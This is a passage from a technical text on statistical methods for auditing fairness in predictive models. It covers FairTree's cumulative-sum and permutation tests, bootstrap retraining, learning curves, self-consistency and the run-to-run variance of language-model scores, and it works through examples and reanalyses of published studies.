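The five steps do not help an auditor decide where to divide people by age or working hours. Analysts often split such variables at an arbitrary point, such as the median, as *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) points out. Debelak's method, FairTree, searches for the split point instead.

The psychometric tests behind it check for measurement invariance, meaning that people of equal ability have the same chance of a given score whatever their age or background. In *Tests of measurement invariance without subgroups*, Merkle and Zeileis adapted econometric tests for finding when a relationship changed, replacing time with a personal characteristic such as age. In one artificial data set, they made three verbal tests work differently for students under 16, and the method located the change at about age 16.1.

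FairTree's preferred version, the fluctuation test, begins by sorting people by one characteristic, such as age. It then subtracts the mean residual of the whole sample from each residual and adds up the results, starting with the youngest person. After k people, the scaled sum is

**W(k) = [(r₁ − r̄) + … + (rₖ − r̄)] / (s√n),**

where r̄ is the mean of all n residuals and s is their standard deviation. The sum starts at zero and must return to zero at the end. If mean error is unrelated to age, the sum wanders at random in between, and in large samples it behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path that is fixed at both ends. Such a path moves more than 1.358 away from zero only 5% of the time, so a larger peak is significant at the 5% level.

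Suppose there are 400 pupils, the model marks the younger half 1 mark too low on average and the older half 1 mark too high, and the standard deviation of all the residuals is 5. After 200 pupils the unscaled sum is about −200. Dividing by 5 × √400 = 100 gives −2, which is beyond the critical value. The age of the 200th pupil is the estimated place to split. More generally, if a share t of the people come before the break,

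**expected peak ≈ √n × t(1 − t) × difference in mean error ÷ standard deviation.**

FairTree next applies what Debelak calls conditional centring. If the first test is significant, it subtracts from each residual the mean residual on the same side of the break. Otherwise, it subtracts the overall mean from every residual. This prevents the error in the example with 40 and 360 pupils, where a difference in means looked like a difference in spread.

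FairTree then squares the centred residuals and runs the same cumulative-sum test on the squares. A significant result means that the spread of the errors changes with age. Because there are two tests, each counts towards the label only if it is significant at the 0.025 level. The label is "bias", "variance", "both" or "neither". "Variance" here refers only to the spread of the errors, which may be wide because of noise in the outcome rather than too little data.

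Conditional centring allows for only one break. Suppose a model marks the youngest and oldest quarters of pupils 4 marks too high and everyone in between 4 marks too low. A split after the youngest quarter leaves both errors among the remaining pupils, which adds about 14 to the variance in that group. The first label could then be "both", although the model's only fault is local bias. Splitting the older pupils again would separate the two errors.

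FairTree normally makes such further splits. It tests every characteristic, splits the sample on the one with the smallest p-value, and repeats this in each part. It stops when no test is significant or the part is too small to split. To limit false alarms, it applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five characteristics and an overall level of 0.05, each test needs a p-value below 0.01 to be significant. The resulting tree can isolate a combination such as boys who wrote on one topic. The errors measured in these groups need checking on new data, because the search selected the groups for their unusual errors.

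Categories such as occupation have no natural order, so FairTree uses half of the data to rank them by mean residual and tests the other half in that order. Merkle, Fan and Zeileis (2012) point out in *Testing for Measurement Invariance with Respect to an Ordinal Variable* that people in the same category have no unique order either. If a test of this kind takes the largest cumulative sum over all people, its result can depend on how the file was sorted. They therefore read the sums only at the boundaries between categories. For unordered categories, they describe a statistic that adds up each category's scores separately and so needs no ranking.

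### The permutation variant

Debelak also offers a simpler test, which compares the average squared error of two groups. It shuffles the group labels 5,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference is extreme compared with the shuffled ones, the groups' average squared errors differ significantly. For a continuous characteristic such as age, the test tries every possible cutoff for dividing the sample into two groups.

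This variant makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but squaring discards the direction of the errors, which makes bias much harder to detect. Suppose two groups of 500 have mean errors of 0 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in mean error is 6.3 standard errors. The mean squared errors differ by only 0.2² = 0.04, which is about 1.8 standard errors.

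### What the simulations found

The simulations imitate essay scoring on a scale from 1 to 4. In the first set, Debelak gave two equally large groups the same spread of errors but different mean errors. Each data set had five binary characteristics, only one of which was related to the error. Debelak generated 1,000 data sets for each combination of sample size and difference in mean error. The table shows how often each test flagged at least one characteristic.

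| People tested | False positives, fluctuation | False positives, permutation | Detection of a 0.2 difference, fluctuation | Detection of a 0.2 difference, permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 200 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 42.8% | 6.2% |
| 500 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 93.5% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 3.2% | 100% | 17.4% |

Neither test produced many false alarms. The fluctuation test's false alarm rate was below 5% at every sample size, and Merkle and Zeileis also found the corresponding maximum test somewhat conservative. But with 100 people, neither test was much use for detecting a difference of 0.2, and the permutation test flagged such data sets hardly more often than data sets with no difference. Debelak also tested SliceLine, an earlier tool that searches for groups with high error. It found nothing at its default setting, but at a more sensitive setting it flagged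 94.3% of the 100-person data sets with no difference.

The fluctuation test was weaker when one group was small. In samples of 500 with a difference of 0.25, it detected the difference in 99.9% of cases when the groups were equal in size, 90.8% when the smaller group had 100 people and 31.5% when it had 50. Detection fell because the expected peak depends on t(1 − t), which is 0.25 for equal groups but only 0.09 when the smaller group makes up a tenth of the sample.

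The five-step procedure does not have this weakness. With groups of 50 and 450 people and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in mean error is 0.075, so a difference of 0.25 is more than three standard errors. An auditor who already suspects a particular small group should compare it with the rest directly. Merkle and colleagues get a similar benefit with the cumulative-sum approach by dividing the sum at each boundary by √(t(1 − t)).

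In the second set of simulations, Debelak checked the labels by creating differences in mean error, in spread, in both or in neither, using samples of 500 with two equal groups. The percentages below are averages over three sizes of difference.

| True difference | Label from fluctuation test: bias / variance / both / neither | Label from permutation test: bias / variance / both / neither |
|---|---|---|
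| Bias | 89 / 0 / 5 / 6 | 47 / 0 / 2 / 51 |
| Variance | 0 / 83 / 2 / 14 | 0 / 93 / 1 / 6 |
| Both | 10 / 7 / 80 / 3 | 25 / 38 / 27 / 10 |
| Neither | 2 / 2 / 0 / 96 | 0 / 5 / 1 / 94 |

The fluctuation test labelled 89% of the bias-only cases correctly, compared with 47% for the permutation test. Nearly all the permutation test's failures were missed differences rather than wrong labels, as expected from a test of squared errors. The permutation test did slightly better than the fluctuation test when only the spread differed. When both bias and spread differed, it identified only one of them in 63% of cases, so an auditor who relied on its label would fix only part of the problem.

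These results may be better than an auditor would get in practice. The simulated errors were normally distributed before rounding and changed abruptly between two equal groups. Real errors often include a few extreme values, and bias may change gradually with age. A third set of simulations was more varied. In one case, only boys writing on one topic lost marks, and the fluctuation test identified the problem in every data set, while the permutation test did so in 52%.

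### When the wrong characteristic gets the blame

One of these further simulations concerned confounding. The model scored essays on one topic 0.3 too low, whoever wrote them, but 70% of boys chose one topic and 70% of girls chose another. The fluctuation test flagged something in every data set but identified the right characteristic in only 66% of them. The permutation test flagged something in 55% and identified the right characteristic in 48%.

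Suppose 70% of boys and 15% of girls choose the topic that the model marks too low. The mean error is then −0.21 for boys and −0.045 for girls, even though the model treats boys and girls the same when they write on the same topic. The difference by gender is real, and testing more people would only confirm it. To find the cause, the auditor has to compare boys and girls within each topic.

Mbekeani and Koretz (2024) found this pattern in real data in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*. Earlier studies of US college admissions tests had found that Black and Hispanic students earned lower first-year grades on average than their scores predicted. Mbekeani and Koretz followed students who left New York City's public high schools in 2011 and enrolled at the City University of New York. Once they accounted for school characteristics, predictions did not differ by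 race or ethnicity among students from the same high school. Overprediction was instead associated with the school's share of Black and Hispanic students. An auditor with only race labels would have attributed this difference between schools to the students themselves.

### A test with known faults

Debelak then tried FairTree on the Adult census data set, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A random forest got 85.5% of the test cases right. Debelak altered its predictions by adding 0.35 for everyone under 25 and random noise for everyone who worked more than 55 hours a week. The correct labels were therefore "bias" for age and "variance" for working hours.

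The permutation test gave both of those labels. The fluctuation test detected both faults but labelled each one "both". Neither test flagged a shuffled copy of the age column, and both tests found a difference by education that Debelak had not introduced.

Debelak thinks the fluctuation test gave the wrong labels because the sample was so large, about 9,000 people, that even minor differences already in the model were significant. The expected-peak formula supports this. With the sample split into two equal groups, a difference in mean error of about 0.06 standard deviations is enough to reach the critical value, compared with 0.24 in a sample of 500. A significant result in a sample this large does not show that a difference matters, so the auditor should also report the size of the difference.

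The binary outcome probably contributed too. If 5% of people in one age range and 40% in another earn over $50,000, and the model gives everyone in each range exactly that probability, the residual variances are about 0.05 and 0.24, even though the model has no fault. Young people seldom have high incomes, so a significant change in variance with age was likely even before Debelak altered anything. "Both" may therefore describe the residuals correctly but be the wrong label for the fault.

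Debelak tested each characteristic on the whole test set and did not split the resulting parts. If the model's mean error changed further among people over 25, centring at a single break would have left those changes in the squared residuals.

Dividing a continuous characteristic into wide bins made the results worse. When Debelak grouped ages by decade, FairTree put the break at 35 instead of 25, because one bin contained both altered and unaltered predictions. SliceLine missed both faults in the binned data and returned men as the group with high error.

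### Bias and variance in different units

The permutation test's correct labels are less impressive than they look, because they depend on the unit of measurement. After finding a split, this variant calculates the absolute differences in mean error and in variance between the two parts. If one difference is at least 1.5 times the other, the larger one determines the label. Otherwise the label is "both".

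Suppose a model predicts salaries in thousands of dollars, and two groups differ by 2 in mean error and by 9 in variance. Since 9 is more than 1.5 times 2, the label is "variance". In tens of thousands of dollars, the same differences are 0.2 and 0.09, and the label changes to "bias" even though the model and the people are the same. This happens because mean error is in dollars and variance is in squared dollars, so using a unit ten times as large divides the difference in mean error by 10 and the difference in variance by 100.

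With the pooled oximeter figures given earlier, an auditor could also get either label by choosing the unit. The mean errors for Black and White patients differ by 0.72 percentage points and the variances by about 5.6 squared percentage points. The variance difference is the larger number, so the label is "variance". If the auditor writes oxygen levels as fractions, so that 95% becomes 0.95, the differences become 0.0072 and about 0.00056, and the label becomes "bias".

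The choice of scale probably also affected the simulations. When both parts differed, Debelak set the difference in mean error to δ and raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ. Before rounding, the variances therefore differ by δ + δ², and the ratio of this difference to the difference in mean error is 1 + δ. For Debelak's three values of δ, the ratio runs from 1.15 to 1.4, just below the limit of 1.5, so a little sampling error is enough to change the label to "variance". If the essay scale had run from 10 to 40 instead of 1 to 4, the ratio would have been ten times as large and the label would almost always have been "variance".

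A better comparison uses the square of each group's mean error. It has the same unit as the variance, and the two differences add up to the error gap:

**error gap = difference in squared mean error + difference in spread of errors.**

If the mean errors in the salary example are 2 and 0, the squared mean errors contribute 4 to the gap and the spreads contribute 9, so bias accounts for 31% of the gap. Measuring salary in tens of thousands of dollars changes the contributions to 0.04 and 0.09, but bias still accounts for 31%.

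This calculation requires each group's mean error, not just the difference between them. Mean errors of 5 and 3 also differ by 2, but their squares differ by 16. Mean errors of +1 and −1 contribute nothing to the gap, even though the model overpredicts for one group and underpredicts for the other, so the auditor should report the signed mean errors alongside the split. The two contributions can also have opposite signs, as in the essay groups, where they are 16 and −16. Percentages of the gap are then meaningless, and the auditor should give the amounts instead.

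### Errors that all groups share

FairTree tests for differences between groups, so it can miss a systematic error that affects everyone. If a model scores every pupil 4 marks too low, the overall mean residual is −4. The first fluctuation test subtracts this mean from each residual, so the cumulative sum stays near zero and the test gives the same result as for a model with no mean error. The permutation test also misses the error, because scoring everyone 4 marks too low raises the squared error equally in every group.

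Step 2 of the procedure avoids this by comparing each group's mean error with zero. The same care is needed when reading regression output. For example, the code by Loukina and colleagues uses the largest group as the reference by default. The coefficients show how the other groups differ from that group, whose own mean error is in the intercept, so the coefficients can all be small even when the error is large for every group.

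For yes-or-no outcomes, *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) offers a cumulative-sum test that does detect shared errors. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and uses part of the data to train several models that predict the residuals. The simplest version of the test checks for underestimated risk. It ranks the remaining people by how much the residual models expect their risk to be underestimated. Starting with the largest expected underestimates, it adds up how far the outcomes exceed the predicted risk plus the tolerance, giving more weight to people with larger expected errors. To find the critical value, it simulates outcomes with every true risk set to the predicted risk plus the tolerance.

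If a hospital's model puts everyone's risk of death 10 points too low, these sums keep rising, because the test measures them against the stated risks, not the average residual. Feng and colleagues report that the method had more than twice the power of existing tests when they audited a model of mortality risk. It tests only for systematic error, so the auditor has to compare the spreads separately. A significant result shows that the model is badly calibrated for some group, but not which one. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an audit of skin-cancer models, adds a second step that ranks the variables by their importance in the residual models to suggest which groups are affected.

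## Splitting the error of a training procedure by retraining

Measuring how much of a group's error comes from chance differences between training samples requires retraining the model on other samples and seeing how much its predictions change. The residuals of one deployed model are not enough. Even the model's builders rarely have many fresh samples, so they approximate them by resampling the one they have, a method called the bootstrap.

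### The bootstrap procedure

1. Set aside a test set, usually 20 to 30% of the data, with enough people from each group.
2. Draw cases at random from the remaining training data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original.
3. Train a model on this sample and record its prediction for every person in the test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times.
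5. Calculate the mean and variance of each person's predictions, then average the variances in each group.

The auditor has to split the data into training and test sets before resampling. Otherwise copies of the same person's record can end up in both sets, and the error will look too small. If the cases come in clusters, such as pupils from the same school, the auditor should resample whole schools, because another real sample would probably contain different schools.

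A resample contains some cases several times and leaves out about 37% of the original cases. Each model therefore learns from fewer distinct people than the deployed one did, and Cooper and colleagues note that bootstrap estimates can overstate error. They train 101 models and repeat this on ten splits into training and test data. The whole procedure takes under an hour for the data sets that fairness researchers commonly use. It may require too much computation for a large neural network, and *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) proposes a proxy for the variation between training runs that takes less computation.

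Under squared error, the recorded predictions split each person's error exactly:

**average squared error of the models = training variance + squared error of the averaged prediction.**

Averaging the models' predictions divides the training variance by the number of models. Within a group, the mean of the averaged predictions' residuals estimates the mean bias, and their spread combines outcome noise with local bias. In the earlier invented example of two kinds of essay, the expected squared error was 13. Retraining would give estimates of about 4 for the training variance and about −2 for the mean bias, which contributes another 4 when squared. Retraining alone cannot separate the remaining 5 into its parts, which are 4 from noise and 1 from local bias.

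The auditor should also calculate the group's mean error under each of the 100 models. If these means vary a lot, random differences between training samples shift the whole group's predictions up or down together, so the builders will have to re-estimate any constant correction after every retraining.

### What changing only the random seed misses

Some builders retrain a model on the same data with different random seeds, which set things such as a neural network's starting weights. This captures only part of the training variance:

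**training variance = average variance between seeds + variance between samples,**

where the last term compares predictions after averaging over seeds. If a group has 40 people in the training data, every seed produces a model that learned from the same 40. The seeds cannot show what would have happened with another 40.

For some methods, changing only the random seed reveals no variance. Cooper and colleagues fitted logistic regressions using a solver with no random steps, so repeated runs on the same data should give the same model. But when they trained 101 models on resamples of the COMPAS data on reoffending, for more than a fifth of the people in the test set, at least 15 models disagreed with the majority.

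Changing only the random seed can greatly affect a neural network's results. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* describes 25 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their seed and still varied significantly in fairness tests. It also calls data splitting a rarely studied source of randomness. A builder with enough computing power should change the sample and the seed together, and also retrain on a few of the samples with several seeds each to see how much each source contributes.

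If the training data includes no Welsh speakers, the resamples won't either, and the models trained on them may make similar predictions for Welsh speakers that are all wrong. Cooper and colleagues also hold the training settings fixed and leave out data collection, so their figures omit variation from both.

Small groups are also a problem, because if only three people in a group have the outcome that the model predicts, about 5% of resamples will contain none of them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds a similar problem when auditors resample the test set to put an interval around a gap between groups. With few people and a rare outcome, many resamples lack some kind of case entirely, and the intervals are too narrow and off-centre. The paper uses Bayesian intervals instead when any of the counts is below ten.

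Resampling only the training data also leaves out sampling error in the test set. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes both training variation and test-set sampling error by using a nested bootstrap, which resamples the whole data set in an outer loop and the training part again in an inner loop. The variation within one outer draw comes from training, while the variation between outer draws also reflects which people were in the data. As before, all copies of a person have to stay on the same side of the split.

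### Group learning curves

The bootstrap measures training variance at the present sample size. To forecast what more data would do, builders can train on subsets of increasing size and plot each group's average test error against the number of training cases. Chen and colleagues fit a curve of this form to each group:

**error = αn^(−β) + δ.**

Here n is the number of training cases, α sets the height of the part of the error that falls as n grows, and β sets how fast that part falls. With β = 0.5, four times as much data halves that part. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

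The part of the error that falls as training data grows is mostly training variance, but it can include bias. With more cases, a decision tree can make finer distinctions, so its systematic errors may shrink too. The floor that remains consists of outcome noise and any bias that would persist with unlimited data. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship stays wrong no matter how much data is added. For error rates, which use zero-one loss, the falling part reflects net variance, and more data can raise the error on cases that most retrained models get wrong.

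The curve also depends on whose data n counts. Chen and colleagues define each group's curve by the number of people from that group, but a shared model learns about one group partly from the other's data. When they fitted a separate classifier for each group, both groups' error rates rose because each classifier had less data. A curve drawn by enlarging the whole data set therefore shows a different effect from one drawn by adding people from only one group.

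Builders should extrapolate each group's curve rather than the gap between them. Chen and colleagues show that two such curves can cross up to twice. For example, with n in thousands of cases, 100/n² + 1 starts above 50/n, drops below it at about 2,100 cases and rises above it again at about 48,000. Someone who measured only up to the first crossing would see the gap closing and might expect it to stay closed.

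### Why the floor is hard to estimate

The floor describes a sample size that nobody has, and curves with very different floors can look almost the same over the sizes that builders can test. Suppose one group's error rate follows 2n^(−0.25), with a floor of zero, and compare it with 7.2n^(−0.5) + 0.128:

| Training cases | Error with a floor of 0 | Error with a floor of 0.128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
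| 3,000 | 0.270 | 0.259 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 0.135 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 cases, the curves never differ by much more than 0.01. If the test set has 400 people from this group, an error rate near 0.26 has a standard error of about 0.02, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. But if one curve is right, more data will eventually remove all the error, while if the other is right, well over half of the error at 10,000 cases will remain.

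Chen and colleagues had this problem in simulated data whose noise they knew. They trained models on samples of 32 to about 131,000 cases, 200 times at each size, and extrapolated from several points in that range, but they still could not estimate the floors accurately. They attribute this to the part of the error that falls as the sample grows, which tends to dominate the curve at practical sample sizes.

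A learning curve is more useful for forecasting the effect of doubling the data than for estimating the noise, because doubling stays close to the measured sizes, where curves that fit equally well tend to agree. In the example, both curves predict an error rate of about 0.17 or 0.18 at 20,000 cases.

### What more data did in three experiments

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, adding data had the largest effect on income prediction. They used a random forest to predict who earned over $50,000 in the Adult census data, and averaged the results over 50 random splits at each training size. They measured the false negative rate, which is the share of high earners whom the model classifies as low earners. The gap in this rate between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 cases.

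More data would not help equally with both kinds of mistake. In a model trained on 80% of the full data, the false negative rate was 0.448 for women and 0.388 for men, a gap of 0.06. The fitted curves predict that unlimited data would shrink this gap by 40%, to about 0.04. The false positive rate was 0.033 for women and 0.111 for men, a gap of about 0.08, and the curves predict the same gap with unlimited data. These forecasts are as uncertain as the estimated floors of the curves. The predicted 40% fall may also be somewhat too large, because Chen and colleagues tuned the random forest's settings on the whole data set, and those settings may have been poorly suited to the small samples.

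They then looked for groups with an especially large gap between women and men. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in other occupations. They suggest that the features explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help.

Chen and colleagues predicted hospital deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from the words in their clinical notes. As the training set grew, the average error fell in every ethnic group, and some of the differences between groups shrank. Using a topic model, which sorts notes by the words that tend to occur together, they then identified notes about cancer as a problem area. Error rates there ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients in the category "Other". More training data did not reduce the error for every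 ethnic group among cancer patients, so they recommended collecting new features, such as laboratory results.

That advice may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. With 832 Hispanic patients and 50 topics, the notes on cancer would amount to about 17 Hispanic patients if all topics were equally common. Doubling the whole data set would add about 17 more, so a flat curve does not rule out a benefit from adding several hundred. Different death rates may also explain some of the difference in error. Across all topics, 10% of Hispanic patients and 18% of those in "Other" died in hospital.

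Chen and colleagues considered the book reviews the clearest case for collecting data from one group. The ratings ran from 1 to 5 stars, and 82% of the reviews were of books by men. The mean squared errors given earlier, 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, came from a random forest trained on most of the data. The fitted floors were 0.0011 and 0.0013, so Chen and colleagues inferred that noise explained almost none of the gap. But a floor of 0.0011 would mean a typical error of 0.03 stars. Two reviewers can write much the same thing and give different ratings, so it is hard to believe floors this low or any conclusion drawn from the small difference between them.

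In the second part of the experiment, Chen and colleagues kept 1,939 reviews of books by men in the training data and increased the number of reviews of books by women from a tenth of that to an equal number. This time they used linear regression. The error for women's books fell far below both the error for men's books and the random forest's 0.358. They concluded that targeted sampling might eliminate the gap.

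However, the full training set already contained about 1,900 reviews of books by women. The balanced set had no more of these, but it had far fewer reviews of books by men. So the improvement must have come from the balance or the change of model, not from extra data about women's books. If the balance was responsible, giving the existing reviews of women's books more weight in training could achieve much the same thing without collecting more reviews. The gap also reversed instead of closing, so equal numbers of reviews did not produce equal errors.

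Chen and colleagues inferred variance in these experiments from what happened when the training set changed. As Cooper and colleagues point out, this is not a direct measurement.

### Self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues measured the disagreement between retrained models directly, using the self-consistency score described earlier. If B₀ of the B models put a person in class 0 and the other B₁ put that person in class 1, then

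**self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).**

Self-consistency is 1 if all 101 models agree and 0.495 if they split 50 to 51. It reaches 0.75 only if at least 87 models agree. If the predicted classes are coded as 0 and 1, the training variance under squared loss for one person is half of (1 − self-consistency), with B − 1 as the variance's denominator.

The measure does not use the person's actual outcome, so a self-consistent prediction can be wrong every time. Cooper and colleagues see this as an advantage when the recorded outcomes may be unfair, as arrest records can be. But for the same reason, self-consistency can't replace a measure of error.

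The table shows the share of people in each group whose self-consistency was below 0.75 and the average error rate of the individual models. The COMPAS data cover 6,167 people, and the version of Adult used here covers 30,162.

| Data and model | Group | Self-consistency below 0.75 | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | Non-white / white | 23% / 22% | 33.0% / 33.2% |
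| COMPAS, random forest | Non-white / white | 54% / 54% | 36.9% / 35.9% |
| COMPAS, decision tree | Non-white / white | 62% / 64% | 38.8% / 38.2% |
| Adult, logistic regression | Women / men | 2% / 4% | 7.8% / 19.1% |
| Adult, random forest | Women / men | 11% / 28% | 9.0% / 21.2% |
| Adult, decision tree | Women / men | 18% / 38% | 10.8% / 23.1% |

The type of model strongly affects how arbitrary a person's prediction is. On COMPAS, replacing decision trees with logistic regression reduced the share of people with low self-consistency by almost two thirds and also lowered the error rate, without any new data collection. When the variance term is large, builders should probably try a simpler model before collecting more cases.

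Low self-consistency is also weak evidence that a group has too little training data. About two thirds of the people in the Adult data are men, yet predictions for men were much less consistent than predictions for women. A more likely reason is that more men have incomes near $50,000, where a small change in the model changes the predicted class. The models predicted a low income for about nine in ten women, usually with little disagreement.

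The Adult results also suggest that training variance explains little of the gap in error between men and women. Among men, the share with low self-consistency ranged from 4% to 38% across the three types of model, but the gap in error stayed between 11 and 12.5 percentage points. If variance were the main cause, the gap should have been much smaller under logistic regression. Men's incomes are probably harder to predict, since predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong for about 32% of men and 11% of women.

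### Are most benchmarks close to fair?

The best-known conclusion of Cooper and colleagues' paper, first posted in 2023, is that most benchmarks for fair classification are "close-to-fair" once one accounts for arbitrary predictions. They tested this on COMPAS, Adult, two credit data sets, newer census data from California and US mortgage applications. For each task, they averaged the groups' error rates over many retrained models. They also built ensembles that decline to classify people with low self-consistency. In almost every task, the remaining differences between groups were small, even without any method for making the models fairer. Adult was one of two exceptions.

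Part of this conclusion seems to rest on a mistake in how Cooper and colleagues calculated the false positive and false negative rates. They correctly define the false positive rate as the share of wrong predictions among people with a negative outcome, and the false negative rate as the share among people with a positive one. But in their detailed results for COMPAS and Adult, the two rates add up to the group's total error rate, which happens only if both are shares of the whole group.

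The published figures are enough to recover the proper rates. For white people in COMPAS, the logistic regressions predicted on average that 30.8% would reoffend. They were wrong about 12.6% of the group, so they correctly identified 18.2%. They also missed 20.7% who did reoffend. Altogether, 38.9% reoffended, and the false negative rate is 20.7/38.9, or 53%. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table:

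| Data, model and group | Published false positives / negatives | Recalculated false positive / negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression, non-white | 14.7% / 18.3% | 29% / 37% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, white | 12.6% / 20.7% | 21% / 53% |
| Adult, random forest, women | 3.7% / 5.3% | 4% / 46% |
| Adult, random forest, men | 9.7% / 11.6% | 14% / 37% |

On COMPAS, the gaps are about 8 and 16 percentage points rather than the published 2.1 and 2.4. The ensembles don't remove these gaps, which are about 9 and 21 points when recalculated among the people whom the basic version still classified. Cooper and colleagues were surprised that their COMPAS differences were so much smaller than those in earlier work. The way they calculated the rates probably explains much of the discrepancy.

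On Adult, the published figures suggest that the models miss high-earning men more often than high-earning women, but the corrected figures show the opposite. Chen and colleagues also reported a higher false negative rate for women, 45% compared with 39% for men, using a random forest on the same census data. Predictions for women were more self-consistent than those for men, but for many high-earning women they were consistently wrong.

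The total error rates do not have this problem. On COMPAS, they are nearly equal for the two groups under all three types of model. The benchmark is therefore close to fair if fairness means equal overall error, but not if it means equal false positive and false negative rates, the definition Cooper and colleagues set out to test.

Averaging over retrained models can also hide unfairness. Suppose half of the models have an error rate 6 points higher for women and the other half have one 6 points higher for men. The average gap is zero, but any model the builders deploy has a gap of 6 points. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no individual model attains the average. Builders should therefore report how much the gap varies between retrained models as well as its average.

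That variation is the more secure part of the findings. Cooper and colleagues report that individual models trained on the same task had radically different error rates for the groups, and that researchers often compare only a handful of models. A large gap between groups in one model may mostly disappear in another. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites the work for the more cautious point that conclusions about fairness can mislead if they ignore how arbitrary individual predictions are.

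### Disagreement among equally good models

Besides retraining, another way to get models that disagree is to look for different models that perform about equally well on the same data. Researchers call the resulting conflicts between individual predictions predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) studies these conflicts in medicine and finds that an ensemble of as few as five models can substantially reduce them if it is allowed to abstain.

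*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) applies the self-consistency formula to such a set. The researchers used a search procedure to find less discriminatory models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. Each run found too few models to measure disagreement well, so they ran the search from ten starting points and pooled the results. Any model in the pool was a plausible candidate for deployment.

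A self-consistency of 0.7 means different things in this pool and across bootstrap models. In the pool, it reflects how much a person's result depends on which acceptable model the builders choose. Only the bootstrap figure estimates the training variance in the split, because it reflects how much the result depends on who was in the training data. More training data should usually reduce that variance, but equally accurate models may still disagree about someone however large the sample is, and the builders then have to decide how to choose between them.

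In a comparison of many subgroups, one with only 20 patients can easily have the highest average disagreement by chance. A search for the subgroups with the most arbitrary predictions will therefore tend to pick out the smallest ones unless it corrects for this. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) does so by using shrinkage, which pulls unreliable estimates towards a common average, and by correcting its tests for the number of comparisons.

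## Splitting the error of a model that answers differently each time

A language model can give the same essay 61 marks on one run and 55 on the next without being retrained. This happens because it writes its answer one piece of text at a time and usually picks each piece at random from several likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are. This variation can be large. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) ran a system ten times on each patient's record, and its output was highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients.

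Unlike training variance, this answer variance is cheap to measure, because the auditor only has to run the same case again. The squared error for one case splits as it did across retrained models:

**average squared error = answer variance + (mean answer − outcome)².**

If the auditor runs each case only once, the answer variance adds to the spread of errors and can be mistaken for local bias or outcome noise. Running each case several times separates answer variance from both but, like retraining, doesn't separate local bias from outcome noise.

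### Repeating each case

1. Choose test cases with known outcomes from each group.
2. Run each case k times with the settings that users will have. Start a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
3. For each case, calculate the mean answer and the variance s² of the answers, dividing by k − 1.
4. Square the difference between the mean answer and the outcome, then subtract s²/k.
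5. Average the results of steps 3 and 4 in each group and compare the groups.
6. Repeat the exercise with several wordings of the instructions.

Step 4 is necessary because the mean of k answers still varies by chance. Its variance is the answer variance divided by k, so its squared error is too large by that amount on average.

Suppose a model marks two essays from each of two groups, and marks each essay five times. *iRULER* (2026) also used five runs per essay to check how consistent its scoring was.

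| Group and human mark | Model's five marks | Mean error | Answer variance (s²) | Corrected squared bias | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 65 | 57, 59, 60, 61, 63 | −5 | 5 | 25 − 1 = 24 | 29 |
| A, 55 | 49, 51, 52, 53, 55 | −3 | 5 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 13 |
| B, 62 | 55, 59, 61, 63, 67 | −1 | 20 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 17 |
| B, 50 | 47, 51, 53, 55, 59 | +3 | 20 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 25 |

The average squared error is 21 in both groups. Group A has a squared bias of 16 and an answer variance of 5, while group B has a squared bias of 1 and an answer variance of 20. Squared bias here includes any noise in the human marks. Without the correction, group B's squared bias would have been 5 instead of 1, so skipping step 4 inflates squared bias most in the group with the least consistent answers. A negative value for a single essay, such as the −3, is an imprecise estimate. The auditor should leave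 it in the average, because replacing it with zero would raise the group's squared bias again.

For a fixed number of model runs, using more essays gives a more precise estimate of a group's mean error than repeating runs on the same essays. Suppose the residuals of the long-run mean answers have a variance of 25 in some group, and the answer variance is 20. If the model marks 100 essays five times each, the standard error of the group's mean error is √((25 + 4)/100), or about 0.54 marks. If it marks 500 essays once each, the standard error is √(45/500) = 0.30 marks. However, the second audit needs five times as many human marks, and it can't measure answer variance, which requires at least two runs on some of the essays.

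### Changing the wording

A model's answers can be stable when an auditor repeats a prompt but change when the auditor rephrases it. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* measured how differently models rate humans and AI systems. Repeated answers to the same prompt had a median intraclass correlation of 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement. But the human–AI differences had an average correlation of 0.53 between one prompt template and another.

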